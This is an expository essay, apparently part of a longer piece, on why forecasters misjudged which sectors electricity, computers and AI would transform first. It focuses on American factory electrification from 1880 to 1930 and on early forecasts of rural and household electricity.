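# Why forecasts misjudged which sectors electricity, computers, the internet and AI would transform first

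## What it means for a technology to transform a sector

A general-purpose technology can be used in many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity, the computer and the internet are the standard examples, and many economists now add generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Since the 1880s, engineers, politicians, business leaders and economists have forecast which parts of the economy each of these technologies would change first. They have often got the order wrong, and sometimes the direction of the change.

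Some forecasters in the 1920s were wrong about the direction in which electricity would change cities. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, predicted in 1925 that it would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slum cities, and Henry Ford was already moving the manufacture of small car parts into village workshops. Instead, electricity helped make cities denser, as Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* recounts. It ran the elevators and lit the interiors of high-rise buildings, and it powered the subways that brought in more workers. The reformers were right that a motor, unlike a steam engine, lets a small workshop stand almost anywhere, but they gave less thought to who would buy the power. People and firms with a stake in the cities used it for their own purposes, and private utilities put off serving the countryside because it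 paid poorly.

### A disputed category

The term "general-purpose technology" goes back to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 asked whether such technologies were "engines of growth". They characterized these technologies by their generality of purpose and by a feedback between the technology and its users, which they called innovation complementarity. Better chips give banks a reason to design new software, and demand for that software gives chip makers a reason to design better chips. An ordinary innovation raises productivity growth only until everyone has it. With a general-purpose technology, as Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, each improvement restarts the cycle, so the effect on growth lasts longer.

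Economists and historians disagree about whether general purpose technologies are a well-defined category. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that the cotton gin arguably had a large effect on productivity despite having one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer with six criteria, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes. This excludes the pen, but it may also exclude electricity, which a definition should cover. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, point out that gas companies competed hard with electricity for the household market in the 1930s. Some scholars count only two or three general purpose technologies since the industrial revolution, whereas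 Bekar and his co-authors include the three-masted sailing ship. Petralia (2018) found no consensus on how to identify one, and notes that an earlier study by Moser and Nicholas had rejected even electricity. Bekar and colleagues reply that technologies lie on a continuum and any line across it will be somewhat arbitrary, as is the line between an oligopoly and a competitive market. That seems a fair defence of the concept as a tool for theorists, but it gives forecasters little help with borderline cases.

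For forecasting, the most important question in this dispute is whether the definition of a general-purpose technology should include a large economic effect. Some economists think it should. If they are right, "this general-purpose technology will have a large effect" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Bekar and colleagues leave the effect out. Their example is the laser, which astronomers, hospitals and shops all use and which made many new products possible. It caused no great upheaval because it fitted into the existing economy. Their view, which seems the better one, separates a technology's generality from the upheaval it causes in a given sector.

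People can't always tell at the time whether a technology is general-purpose. By Bekar and colleagues' criteria, the electronic computer clearly became one between 1950 and 1990, but there is no clear date when it did. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. Any list of past general-purpose technologies therefore includes only those that succeeded, and someone who forecast great things for electricity in 1890 was also assuming, without knowing how likely it was, that electricity would be one of them.

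### Three orderings that forecasts confuse

There are at least three ways to rank which sectors a technology changes first. The first is by adoption, the share of firms, workers or households that use the technology at all. The second is by intensity, how much of a sector's work people do with it. The third is by transformation, how early the technology causes a measurable change in a sector's productivity, employment, prices or structure.

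Suppose someone invents a machine and three sectors buy it. The figures are invented.

| Sector | Half the firms own one by | Share of work done with it in year 20 | Output per hour leaves its old trend in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | year 4 | 5% | no visible change by year 30 |
| Printers | year 8 | 60% | year 18 |
| Warehouses | year 12 | 30% | year 15 |

Hospitals buy the machine early because one is cheap and does the billing. But if it saves a quarter of the labour on 5% of the work, it saves 1.25% of all hours, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the figures. Printers use it for 60% of their work, so saving a quarter of that labour comes to 15% of hours. That saving takes ten years to arrive because they first have to move the presses and retrain the staff. Warehouses buy last, but several of them are new firms in new buildings laid out around the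 machine. They save half the labour on 30% of the work, which is also 15% of hours, and they reach that saving three years before the printers.

So the forecaster who said "hospitals first" is right about adoption, the one who said "printers first" is right about intensity, and the one who said "warehouses first" is right about productivity. Each can cite an accurate statistic. Anyone who checks a forecast about one ranking of sectors against data on another will count some correct forecasts as errors and overlook some real errors.

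Real figures differ in the same way. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work and only 13% used it daily. Even estimates of adoption alone depend on who is surveyed. A Census Bureau survey put the share of American firms using AI at about 17% in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Most of that gap probably comes from the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative 200,000 firms, nearly all small or medium-sized, while McKinsey's responses come mainly from large corporations.

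Economists who compare countries have long distinguished when a country adopts a technology from how intensively people there use it. Two countries can have received the telephone in the same decade and still differ greatly in how many people have one. Curves of a technology's use over time have much the same shape in different countries, but some start later and some run lower. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) measures these two gaps, the adoption lag and the difference in intensity, separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

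A sector's figures can change when little has happened inside it, which can mislead anyone trying to work out which sectors a technology transformed first. Marinescu and her co-authors estimate that electrification accounted for 28.4% of the rise in manufacturing's share of American employment between 1910 and 1940, and for 15.7% of the fall in agriculture's share. Because shares must add up to 100%, agriculture's share drops when factories hire, even if no farmer has bought an electric motor.

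A sector's size also matters when the forecast concerns the whole economy. According to the IMF (2025), steam did little for overall productivity at first partly because the sectors that used it were a small fraction of the economy. A sector that produces 2% of national output can double its productivity and raise the total by only about 2%, so a technology can transform a sector and still have little effect on the national accounts.

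### Why the effect comes later than the purchase

The printers in the invented example wait ten years for their gain because they first need complementary investment, which is spending on the buildings, skills, software, data and new procedures that a technology requires before it produces gains. This spending has varied by technology. The IMF article lists moving workers into factories for steam, rebuilding production lines for electricity, and reshaping firms' administration for computers. The laser needed much less, which is why it could spread with so little notice.

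A firm adopting a new technology can buy some of what it needs, such as buildings and training, but its users have to invent the rest. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this co-invention in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, which examines a forecast that had just gone wrong. In the late 1980s large organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, big central computers that were powerful but hard to use. The proposed replacement, client/server computing, split the work between personal computers on people's desks and shared machines behind them. Technologists expected a fairly quick change because designers would only have to combine the best of the existing products. The sales and share prices of mainframe makers fell sharply, which seemed to support the forecast. But customers moved slowly, and at first they kept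 adding mainframe capacity, though at a slower rate.

Bresnahan and Greenstein used survey data on more than half of the large computing sites in the United States to test the popular explanations of the time: that vendors had locked their customers in, that computing departments were obstructing the change, or that users had misjudged the technology's value. None of these fitted the pattern of which sites moved and when. The cost of co-invention did fit it. That cost was highest at sites with complex or unusual applications, and off-the-shelf software did little to reduce it. Hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's spending, so a forecaster who tracked hardware prices was tracking the smaller part of the total cost.

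Large organisations with complicated work often have the most to gain from a new system, but they also face the highest cost of fitting it to their work. If that cost exceeds the gain for long enough, the sector with the most to gain will change late, so ranking sectors by potential gain can give the wrong order. This inference comes from one transition in one kind of computing, and it may not hold everywhere.

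The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first commercial use and its widespread use or measurable effect. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate that countries adopted 15 technologies of the last two centuries an average of 45 years after their invention, and newer ones faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and finds an average of 41 years, also with shorter lags for newer technologies. It also finds that developing economies use the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. These averages are a poor guide to when the next invention will transform a sector, because they run from invention to a technology's arrival in a country, whereas a sector forecast needs the time from first commercial use to widespread use or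 measurable effect. Both studies also report wide variation around the average.

Then there is the question of what to measure at the end of the lag. Output per hour is the simplest gauge, but it rises whenever a firm buys more equipment of any kind. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity, which is output relative to all measured inputs. Its growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

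growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of hours)

If output grows by 4%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital receives a third of income, the remainder counted as productivity growth is 4 − 1 − 0.67, or about 2.3%. Because it is a remainder, it includes the effects of everything statisticians did not measure, as well as their mistakes. When a printing firm reorganises and spends 5% of its staff's time working out a new layout, statisticians count those hours as an input but do not count the layout as an output, so measured productivity falls even though the firm is doing what it needs to do.

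The remainder doesn't show what caused it, either. To show that electricity transformed manufacturing, one has to compare factories, industries or countries that had more of it with those that had less. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no generalised productivity boost from the spread of electric power. This is a serious difficulty for the view that the technology alone delivers the gain, but less of one for the view that the gain depends on how each country's manufacturers used the power.

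### Judging an old forecast

The same four questions apply to each case, from factory motors to generative AI: who forecast what and when, what happened and by which measure, which constraint the forecaster missed, and whether the forecaster could have seen it at the time. The constraint might be complementary investment, regulation, the rules about who pays, the redesign of organisations, or the cost of supplying the technology to the places that were meant to use it.

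The last question is the hardest to answer fairly, since everything looks visible afterwards. A reasonable test is whether the evidence was already public when the forecaster wrote. The reformers of the 1920s do rather badly on cities by that test. The engineer Frank Sprague had put the first bank of electric elevators into the 14-storey Postal Telegraph Building on Broadway in the 1890s, some thirty years before Pinchot wrote, and TIME describes how such elevators let cities house more people on less land than ever before. Bresnahan and Greenstein's technologists have a better excuse, because nobody could know what it would cost to rebuild a reservation system around the new machines until a few firms had tried.

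Popular collections of famously bad predictions are a poor source because their editors choose quotations for being wrong. A reader cannot learn from them how often forecasters were right, or whether those who were wrong had anything in common. Some of the quotations are also apocryphal. In the best known, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, predicts a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of him saying it. Dated documents are safer because readers can check them against what was known at the time. For example, Popular Science's *Why hasn’t Henry Ford’s ideal power grid become a reality?* quotes a 1922 article in which Ford set out his expectations. Dated documents are biased too, since editors published Ford's views but not those of his foremen, who may have had a better idea of what would happen to the factories.

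## Electricity in American factories, 1880–1930

American manufacturers began running machines with electric motors in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. For most of the next decade, engineers who wrote about motors saw them as a substitute for the steam engine or water wheel, and mostly discussed whether they were cheaper. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs these engineers' expectations from the trade journals and society proceedings of the time.

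Some people expected electric motors to replace small steam engines. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives figures that the engineer Louis Bell presented to the Franklin Institute in January 1891. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while one of 500 to 1,000 horsepower could burn as little as 1.5. A central station with a large engine could therefore sell small amounts of power for less than it cost to produce them with a small engine. Bell put the usual charge at $6 per horsepower per month, so five horsepower cost about as much per day as employing a man to tend the small engine.

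Bell's other expectation was that in large factories, whose engines were already efficient, a motor would pay only if its electricity came from somewhere power was cheaper, such as a waterfall or a coal depot. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, for example, a dam upriver supplied motors in the basement, beside the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

Both forecasts were about the price of power, which mattered little to most manufacturers. Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity for driving machines made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. A factory that cut its power bill by a quarter would have cut its costs by at most 0.75%. If electricity had done only what Bell expected, the savings would have been modest for most firms.

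The economists Thorp, in 1929, and Daugherty, in 1933, were disappointed that energy use in manufacturing had grown less than expected, and much more slowly than in transport (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, *Powering Up Productivity*, 2020). They were discussing energy of every kind, so their disappointment is only rough evidence of what people had expected of electricity.

### From one long shaft to a motor on every machine

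In a steam-powered factory a single engine, usually in the middle of the site, turned iron or steel line shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from those down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The whole network turned from morning to night even if only one machine was busy, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Belts passed between floors through holes in the ceilings, which also let fire spread.

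Manufacturers first adopted electric line-shaft drive, in which a large motor replaced the engine that turned the existing shafts. This could make power cheaper or steadier, but the factory's layout and flow of work stayed the same. Few factories still used this system by the end of the First World War, though a shoe factory in Maine kept it until 1962.

The next step was group drive. H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, argued in 1891 that electricity could distribute power within a factory as well as deliver it there. Spaulding wanted manufacturers to divide their machines into groups and give each group its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting in about 40 workshops.

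Group drive changed factory buildings. Short shafts could point in any direction, so the Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Connecticut could have six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts. Firms could put related operations in one department and move the steam plant to the basement or a separate building. Without belt holes, they could close off rooms against fire, so many paid lower insurance premiums. They could also stop one department's shafts while the others ran. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%.

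Unit drive, the last stage, gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. The United States Government Printing Office, which ran its presses this way in the 1890s, compared it with group drive. With all 13 presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per impression and unit drive used 0.485. With only five running, group drive used more than 0.83 watt-hours, because the motor still had to turn the shaft for all 13, while unit drive still used 0.485.

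The larger effect was on the building and on how work moved through it. Managers could now place machines in the order of production, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter and put in skylights. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been. A firm could extend a department without rehanging any shafts, and a worker could change a machine's speed without leaving the work to shift a belt. The Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

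Most engineers of the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, because giving each machine its own motor required more total motor capacity, often five to seven times as much. A motor that drives a group needs only enough power for the group's average demand, since the machines rarely all work hard at once, but a motor that drives one machine must meet that machine's peak demand. Tool makers also had to redesign their products, which they had always built for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their lines to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

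Nobody at the time collected statistics on which drive system factories used. Devine infers that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. He bases this on debates in the technical press, the dates when suitable machines appeared, and the growth of electric utilities. The order of the stages is well documented, but the dates are approximate.

### Which industries moved first

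Printers led the adoption of electric motors. In 1889 printing and publishing firms had more than a quarter of the roughly 16,000 horsepower of electric motors in American factories. Fine printing needs a steady speed that the pressman can control instantly, and many printers worked in cramped city premises. A lithography company in Boston ran its press rooms from one 10-horsepower motor that took up less than 18 cubic feet. A steam engine would have needed 10 to 15 times the space. Clothing and textile firms were also among the first to adopt motors, because belts and oiled shafts threw greasy dust into the air and onto the cloth.

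The cotton mill that opened at Columbia, South Carolina, in 1894 was one of the most advanced electrified factories in the country, but the textile industry as a whole was slow to follow. In North Carolina, a leading cotton state, 5% of mills used electricity in 1905. The Columbia mill's owners had built it near a river but found no practical way to carry the power to it mechanically. Two bidders, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske, offered large motors that would turn the usual line shafts. General Electric's salesman, S. B. Paine, proposed 17 motors of 65 horsepower, hung from the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. They would run on alternating current, because direct-current motors gave off sparks and the air of a cotton mill is full of lint. The owners accepted this bid although it was the most expensive. General Electric then had to design motors at least six times as powerful as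 any of the type it had built before. This was a case of the co-invention described earlier, although here the supplier did most of the inventing.

Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the country and found that the few with electric motors in 1890 later used less electricity, relative to their size, than the others. The amount of power of any kind that an industry needed before electrification was a better predictor of its later electricity use. An industry with 1% more horsepower per unit of output in 1890 had about 0.67% more electric horsepower per unit of output in 1920. The industries that needed the most power included new ones such as electrical machinery and old ones such as flour milling and ice making. Industries with more literate workers, more office staff or a greater variety of occupations did not use more electricity, and some of these measures were associated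 with lower use.

Bell's price comparison gave roughly the right order of adoption because it favoured users of small amounts of power, such as printers, but it was a poor guide to how intensively industries would use electricity.

### Before and after 1919

The table shows census figures on motors and the economist John Kendrick's indexes of manufacturing productivity, both as reported by Devine. Drive capacity is the total horsepower available to run machines.

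| Year | Electric motors' share of drive capacity | Share of motor capacity running on purchased power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | not recorded | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors grew from a twentieth of factory power capacity to more than half between 1899 and 1919. Over the same period, output per hour rose slowly and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital rose by half.

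The growth rates depend on the period measured. Devine gives 1.3% a year for output per hour before 1919 and 3.1% after, but the second figure runs to 1953, so it averages the 1920s with the Depression and the Second World War. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, isolate the 1920s and find that trend growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. The surge was concentrated in manufacturing. Kendrick's own estimates, which are slightly higher, put the decade's gain in total factor productivity at 76% in manufacturing, 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms, few of which had electricity.

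### Old plant and slow learning

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay. He wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics", alluding to the puzzle over computers in his own day. The line is a little misleading about factories in 1900. Dynamos were lighting streets and moving trams, but motors provided only a twentieth of factory power. Even if every motor had saved its owner the 0.75% of costs calculated above, the saving across all manufacturing would have been about 0.04%. That is too small for any statistician to have detected, so its absence from the statistics needs no special theory. The period from 1909 to 1919 does need explaining, because the share of electric power doubled while total factor productivity barely moved.

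David's answer starts from the factories that already existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old steam-driven factory makes an article for $1.00 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $0.85, plus $0.20 to pay for the building and equipment, for a total of $1.05. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it, so it is cheaper to keep it running until it wears out. A newcomer would get the same benefit from electricity but has to pay for a building and equipment either way. If a new steam factory also costs $0.20 per article, the newcomer compares $1.05 with $1.20 and chooses electricity.

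Many owners who did buy motors added them to their existing equipment as group drive, and so kept the old layout. David and Wright add that purchased power became cheap only after 1914–1917, when the new regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plant, which they could build for unit drive from the start. Managers also had to learn how to design such factories and organise jobs in them.

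The breadth of the surge supports this account. Total factor productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, all except transport equipment, which had done exceptionally well in the decade before. David and Wright compare the pattern to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which come up in odd places. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups, and it fell further in industries that had electrified more.

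Labour also became more expensive in all these industries at the same time. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, until war and then legislation cut off the supply. After 1920, hourly industrial wages relative to general prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so every manufacturer had a reason to use less labour, whether or not the factory had electric motors. David and Wright treat expensive labour and electric power as separate developments that happened to coincide in the 1920s. This is plausible, but it means that nobody can determine electricity's share of the gain from the national figures.

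In Britain, where most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–1937, and was faster in the second half of that period. In Japan it was 4.3% a year in the 1920s, about double the rate in the decades before and after. David and Wright read these as the same process at different speeds. But the British and Japanese surges were much smaller than the American one, which is consistent with Ristuccia and Solomou's doubts about a general boost to productivity.

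### A comparison across counties

David's account predicts the same national figures as a simpler one, in which reorganising a factory was not especially hard and the gains came late because electricity was too expensive to be worthwhile for most manufacturers in most places. Fiszbein and colleagues set out to distinguish between the two explanations.

They used the fact that early electricity was cheap in some places and dear in others. Utilities could not yet send power far at reasonable cost, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than steam stations did. The economists mapped every hydroelectric station of at least 1,000 horsepower listed in a 1912 census and marked the urban counties whose centre lay within 70 kilometres of one. They also ranked industries by horsepower per unit of output in 1890, before factories had electricity to speak of. Their data cover 142 industries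 in 134 areas from 1890 to 1940, between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years. For each later census year they estimated:

change in log productivity since 1890 = γ × (industry's power intensity in 1890 × nearness to hydropower) + industry effect + county effect + error

The industry effect accounts for changes that affected an industry everywhere, such as a new process in steel, and the county effect accounts for anything that helped all the industries in one place, such as a good harbour. γ measures how much larger the gap in productivity growth between power-intensive industries and others is near a dam than far from one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that near a dam productivity grows by 30% in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, and by 20% in hat making, which needs little. Far from any dam the figures are 22% and 18%. The gap is 10 points near the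 dam and 4 points elsewhere, and the method attributes the 6-point difference to cheap electricity.

On this measure the gains came early. By 1900, output per worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of power intensity had grown about 4% more, relative to one at the 25th percentile, in places near hydropower than in other places. The difference was about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before the dams were built. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower also had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a larger share of less skilled production workers.

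Fiszbein and colleagues then compared industries alone, ignoring location, as earlier researchers had done, and found no gains until 1930. They conclude that both findings are correct. Electricity raised productivity quickly where it was cheap, but it was not yet cheap in most places, so the national average rose late. In their view, the main barrier was the price of power, or the lack of any supply, and the need to reorganise was secondary. They also note that a tenth of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity by 1895, so many of the complementary inventions existed.

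The result for 1920 is more reliable than the result for 1900, because the main measure of nearness uses dams on a 1912 map, and some of those may not have been running in 1900. When the economists used only counties that had a plant in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, though a gain still appeared by 1920. The effect is also hard to explain mainly by cheap power. The economists' figures imply that 1% more electric horsepower, relative to output, went with 1.5% more output per worker, yet power made up at most 3% of costs. Either the reorganisation that came with the motors accounted for most of the gain, as David and Devine would expect, or hydropower had some further benefit for industries that used a lot of power.

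Fiszbein and colleagues found that in industries where firms were large in 1890, cheap electricity quickly raised output per worker but hardly raised employment. In industries where firms were small, output and employment both grew strongly, but output per worker showed no clear gain until 1940. The researchers suggest that large firms faced less competition and took the benefit as higher margins, while small firms expanded. Anyone judging a forecast by productivity alone would therefore date electricity's effects on the two kinds of industry some 40 years apart.

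### Cotton mills in North Carolina

County averages cannot show what happened inside a factory, and the original manufacturing census returns for these years no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used annual reports from North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing, which listed factories by name, to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that time the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, and the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

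Damron compared each mill before and after it electrified, and set the change against that of mills that had not switched. Simply comparing electric mills with others would be unfair, since better managers may have bought motors sooner. Electrifying raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. Because the two figures are close, extra machinery and power explain only a little of the gain, and most of it probably came from rearranging the work. Damron found neither more night shifts nor noticeably better cloth in the mills that electrified, though contemporaries had claimed both benefits.

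Mills that switched entirely to electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Differences in management between the mills may explain some of the gap, but the results fit David's view that owners who kept the old system gave up most of the benefit.

If the gain was 10%, it is odd that so many mills waited. Damron's evidence on the reasons supports both sides of the argument:

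- Distance mattered. Among factories outside the textile industry, those within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, and beyond that distance there was no effect.
- So did existing equipment. Mills that ran on water, which cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place, were slower to switch than mills that had to buy coal. After 1915 nearly all new mills chose electricity, well before it was universal among old ones.
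- Money probably mattered too. Corporations were more likely to use electricity than partnerships or single owners, mostly because they had more capital.

A mill's earlier productivity made no difference to when it switched to electricity. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of the 19 had moved into an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Regions with less old plant also had an advantage in switching. In 1929 purchased electricity provided 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41% in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

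These estimates make it harder to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s by motors alone. Between 1919 and 1929 the electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points. If each conversion raised output per worker by 10%, as in the cotton mills, that would have added about 2.5% to average output per worker. Damron's estimate for other industries, based on a smaller group of plants followed from 1915 to 1920, is nearer 25%, which would have added about 6%. Output per hour actually rose by 72%. Yet Damron cites work by David and by Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer that attributes a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in total factor productivity to electrification.

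Part of the difference may lie in factories that were already electric. A firm that replaced group drive with unit drive in 1924 did not change the electric share, although that step freed the layout. The horsepower figures are consistent with this, since unit drive needed far more motor capacity for the same work. *Power in manufacturing*, by Atack and Bateman, gives 333 horsepower per 100 production workers in 1919 and 491 in 1929, a much faster rise than in the decade before. New factories are another part, since an estimate that compares a mill with its own past leaves them out. Expensive labour and Henry Ford's assembly methods, which spread widely in the same years, presumably account for much of the rest. Nobody has yet convincingly divided the total among these causes.

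### What an engineer could have known in 1904

Engineers and manufacturers reported the gains from layout early. At an 1895 meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, one member, Oberlin Smith, said that the saving in power mattered very little compared with the other advantages. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as belts. Forecasters who relied on Bell's comparison of coal bills after 1901 were ignoring better evidence.

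The evidence was biased, because the reports came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result, and some of the most enthusiastic speakers worked for companies that made motors. Damron's 10% for an ordinary cotton mill suggests that most owners could expect less than 20% or 30%.

Timing was harder to predict. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that manufacturers would soon adopt individual motors for even very small machines. Unit drive did become dominant, but roughly 20 years later, and in 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still recommended group drive for many purposes. Dunn could have known one reason for the delay, because in the same published discussion another engineer, F. B. Duncan, insisted that tool makers would first have to redesign their machines completely.

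The cost of supply was only partly foreseeable. In the 1890s, large users of electricity were visibly clustering near water power, as nut and bolt makers and other firms did around Niagara Falls after 1895. A careful forecaster could therefore have predicted where factories would electrify first. Predicting when power would become cheap elsewhere would have taken unusual foresight, because that depended on the steam turbine, mergers among small utilities, and political changes that freed utilities from regulation by individual towns. As late as 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the owners generated themselves.

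Some power sellers understood their customers' difficulty better than the forecasters did. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. Firms with their own generators were hard to persuade. Much of the new business came from small manufacturers who were putting up their own first buildings. Until then they had rented rooms in other people's factories, with a turning shaft included in the rent.

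## Electricity on farms, in homes and in small towns

Inventors were forecasting electric homes before a public supply existed. In May 1882, four months before Thomas Edison opened New York's first commercial power station, St George Lane-Fox told a London audience that a public supply would in time light their houses, "probably" at a twelfth of the cost of gas. He also heated water in an electric pot to show that current could do more than light a room. Gooday (2005) points out in *Electrical futures past* that an inventor with lighting patents needed people to want electricity.

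A. E. Kennelly, Edison's senior electrician, had the same interest when he wrote about the household for Scribner's Magazine in 1890. He described burglar alarms, automatic control of room temperature, clocks that kept time, electric carpet sweepers, and a small train that would bring meals to the table. Most of these, though not the train, are now ordinary. Edison's company wanted customers to see uses for electricity beyond lamps, because gas was a cheap competitor in lighting and became a stronger one in the 1890s.

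William Crookes, a chemist and president of Britain's Institution of Electrical Engineers, made the boldest forecast about farming. In February 1892 he suggested that electricians might destroy the insects and fungi that took a tenth of the crops in some seasons. He said they should also aim to control the weather, so that it rained at night and was sunny by day. The journalist William Stead criticised the article as "sufficient to take away one's breath". In the same article, Crookes correctly predicted that wireless telegraphy was coming soon. His farming ideas failed because nobody found a way to carry them out, whereas later forecasters wrote about machines that already worked.

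Scientific American's *Central Station Current for Farms*, from September 1911, is a good example of the later kind. The country had 6,000 power companies, and nobody had ever founded one to serve a farming region, but the magazine expected city companies to extend their lines to farmers soon, and at a profit. A committee of the National Electric Light Association, the power companies' trade body, had just reported that rural service was profitable where companies had planned it well. Farmers mostly wanted power by day and townspeople wanted light at night, so one generator could serve both. The magazine blamed the slow start on unfamiliarity.

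In 1922 Science and Invention magazine published its "Electric Farm de Luxe", which had a refrigerator, an automatic water pump, motor-driven cream separators and butter churns, and a time switch that kept the hen house lit until nine at night. About 3% of American farms had electricity that year, according to Gizmodo's *How the 1920s Thought Electricity Would Transform Farms Forever*. The magazine advised small farmers to generate their own electricity with a water wheel, a windmill or a petrol engine.

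### Plans to empty the cities

The forecasts of the 1920s were about whole regions. *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, a 1988 article by the historian Thomas Hughes in Invention & Technology, describes the main ones. Governor Pinchot's Giant Power plan of 1925 proposed huge power stations beside the coal mines of western Pennsylvania. High-voltage lines would carry their electricity to the industrial east, with branches to small cities and rural communities on the way. Pinchot told the state's General Assembly that farmers would use electricity to milk cows, cut feed and saw wood, and that electric service would enter daily life "from the cradle to the grave".

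Henry Ford wanted farming to take 25 days a year, with people doing factory work in villages for the rest of it. By 1924 he had 17 men making screws and carburettor parts in a converted flour mill at Nankin, near Detroit, 25 mechanics at Plymouth, 150 women at Phoenix and 350 men making valves at Northville. Small dams supplied the power. Ford said 500 or 1,000 workers ought to be enough for any one factory. He claimed the villages had lower costs than his main plant at Highland Park, but Hughes thinks they would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted unused property and unfinished projects.

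The critic Lewis Mumford took the idea furthest in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). Because each machine could now have its own motor, he expected small automated plants run by skilled technicians, and perhaps lawn mower parts made in farmhouses. He also expected industrial leadership to pass from the coal regions of Europe and the United States to parts of Asia, Africa and South America with plenty of water power.

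### Who had electricity, and when

Edison's Pearl Street station opened with 59 customers. He put it in New York's financial district because many potential customers and investors were nearby, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. In 1907, 25 years later, 8% of Americans lived in homes with electricity, according to Pocket. Gizmodo puts the share of households with electricity at 35% in 1920 and nearly 68% in 1929. *The Value of Rural Electricity* (Lewis and Severnini, 2016) reports that in 1930, 85% of non-farm homes had electricity, but fewer than 10% of farms did.

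| Date | Share of American farms on a power line |
|---|---|
| January 1924 | 2.6% |
| June 1930 | almost 10% |
| January 1935 | 11% |
| 1945 | 46% |
| June 1949 | 78% |
| 1955 | 95% |

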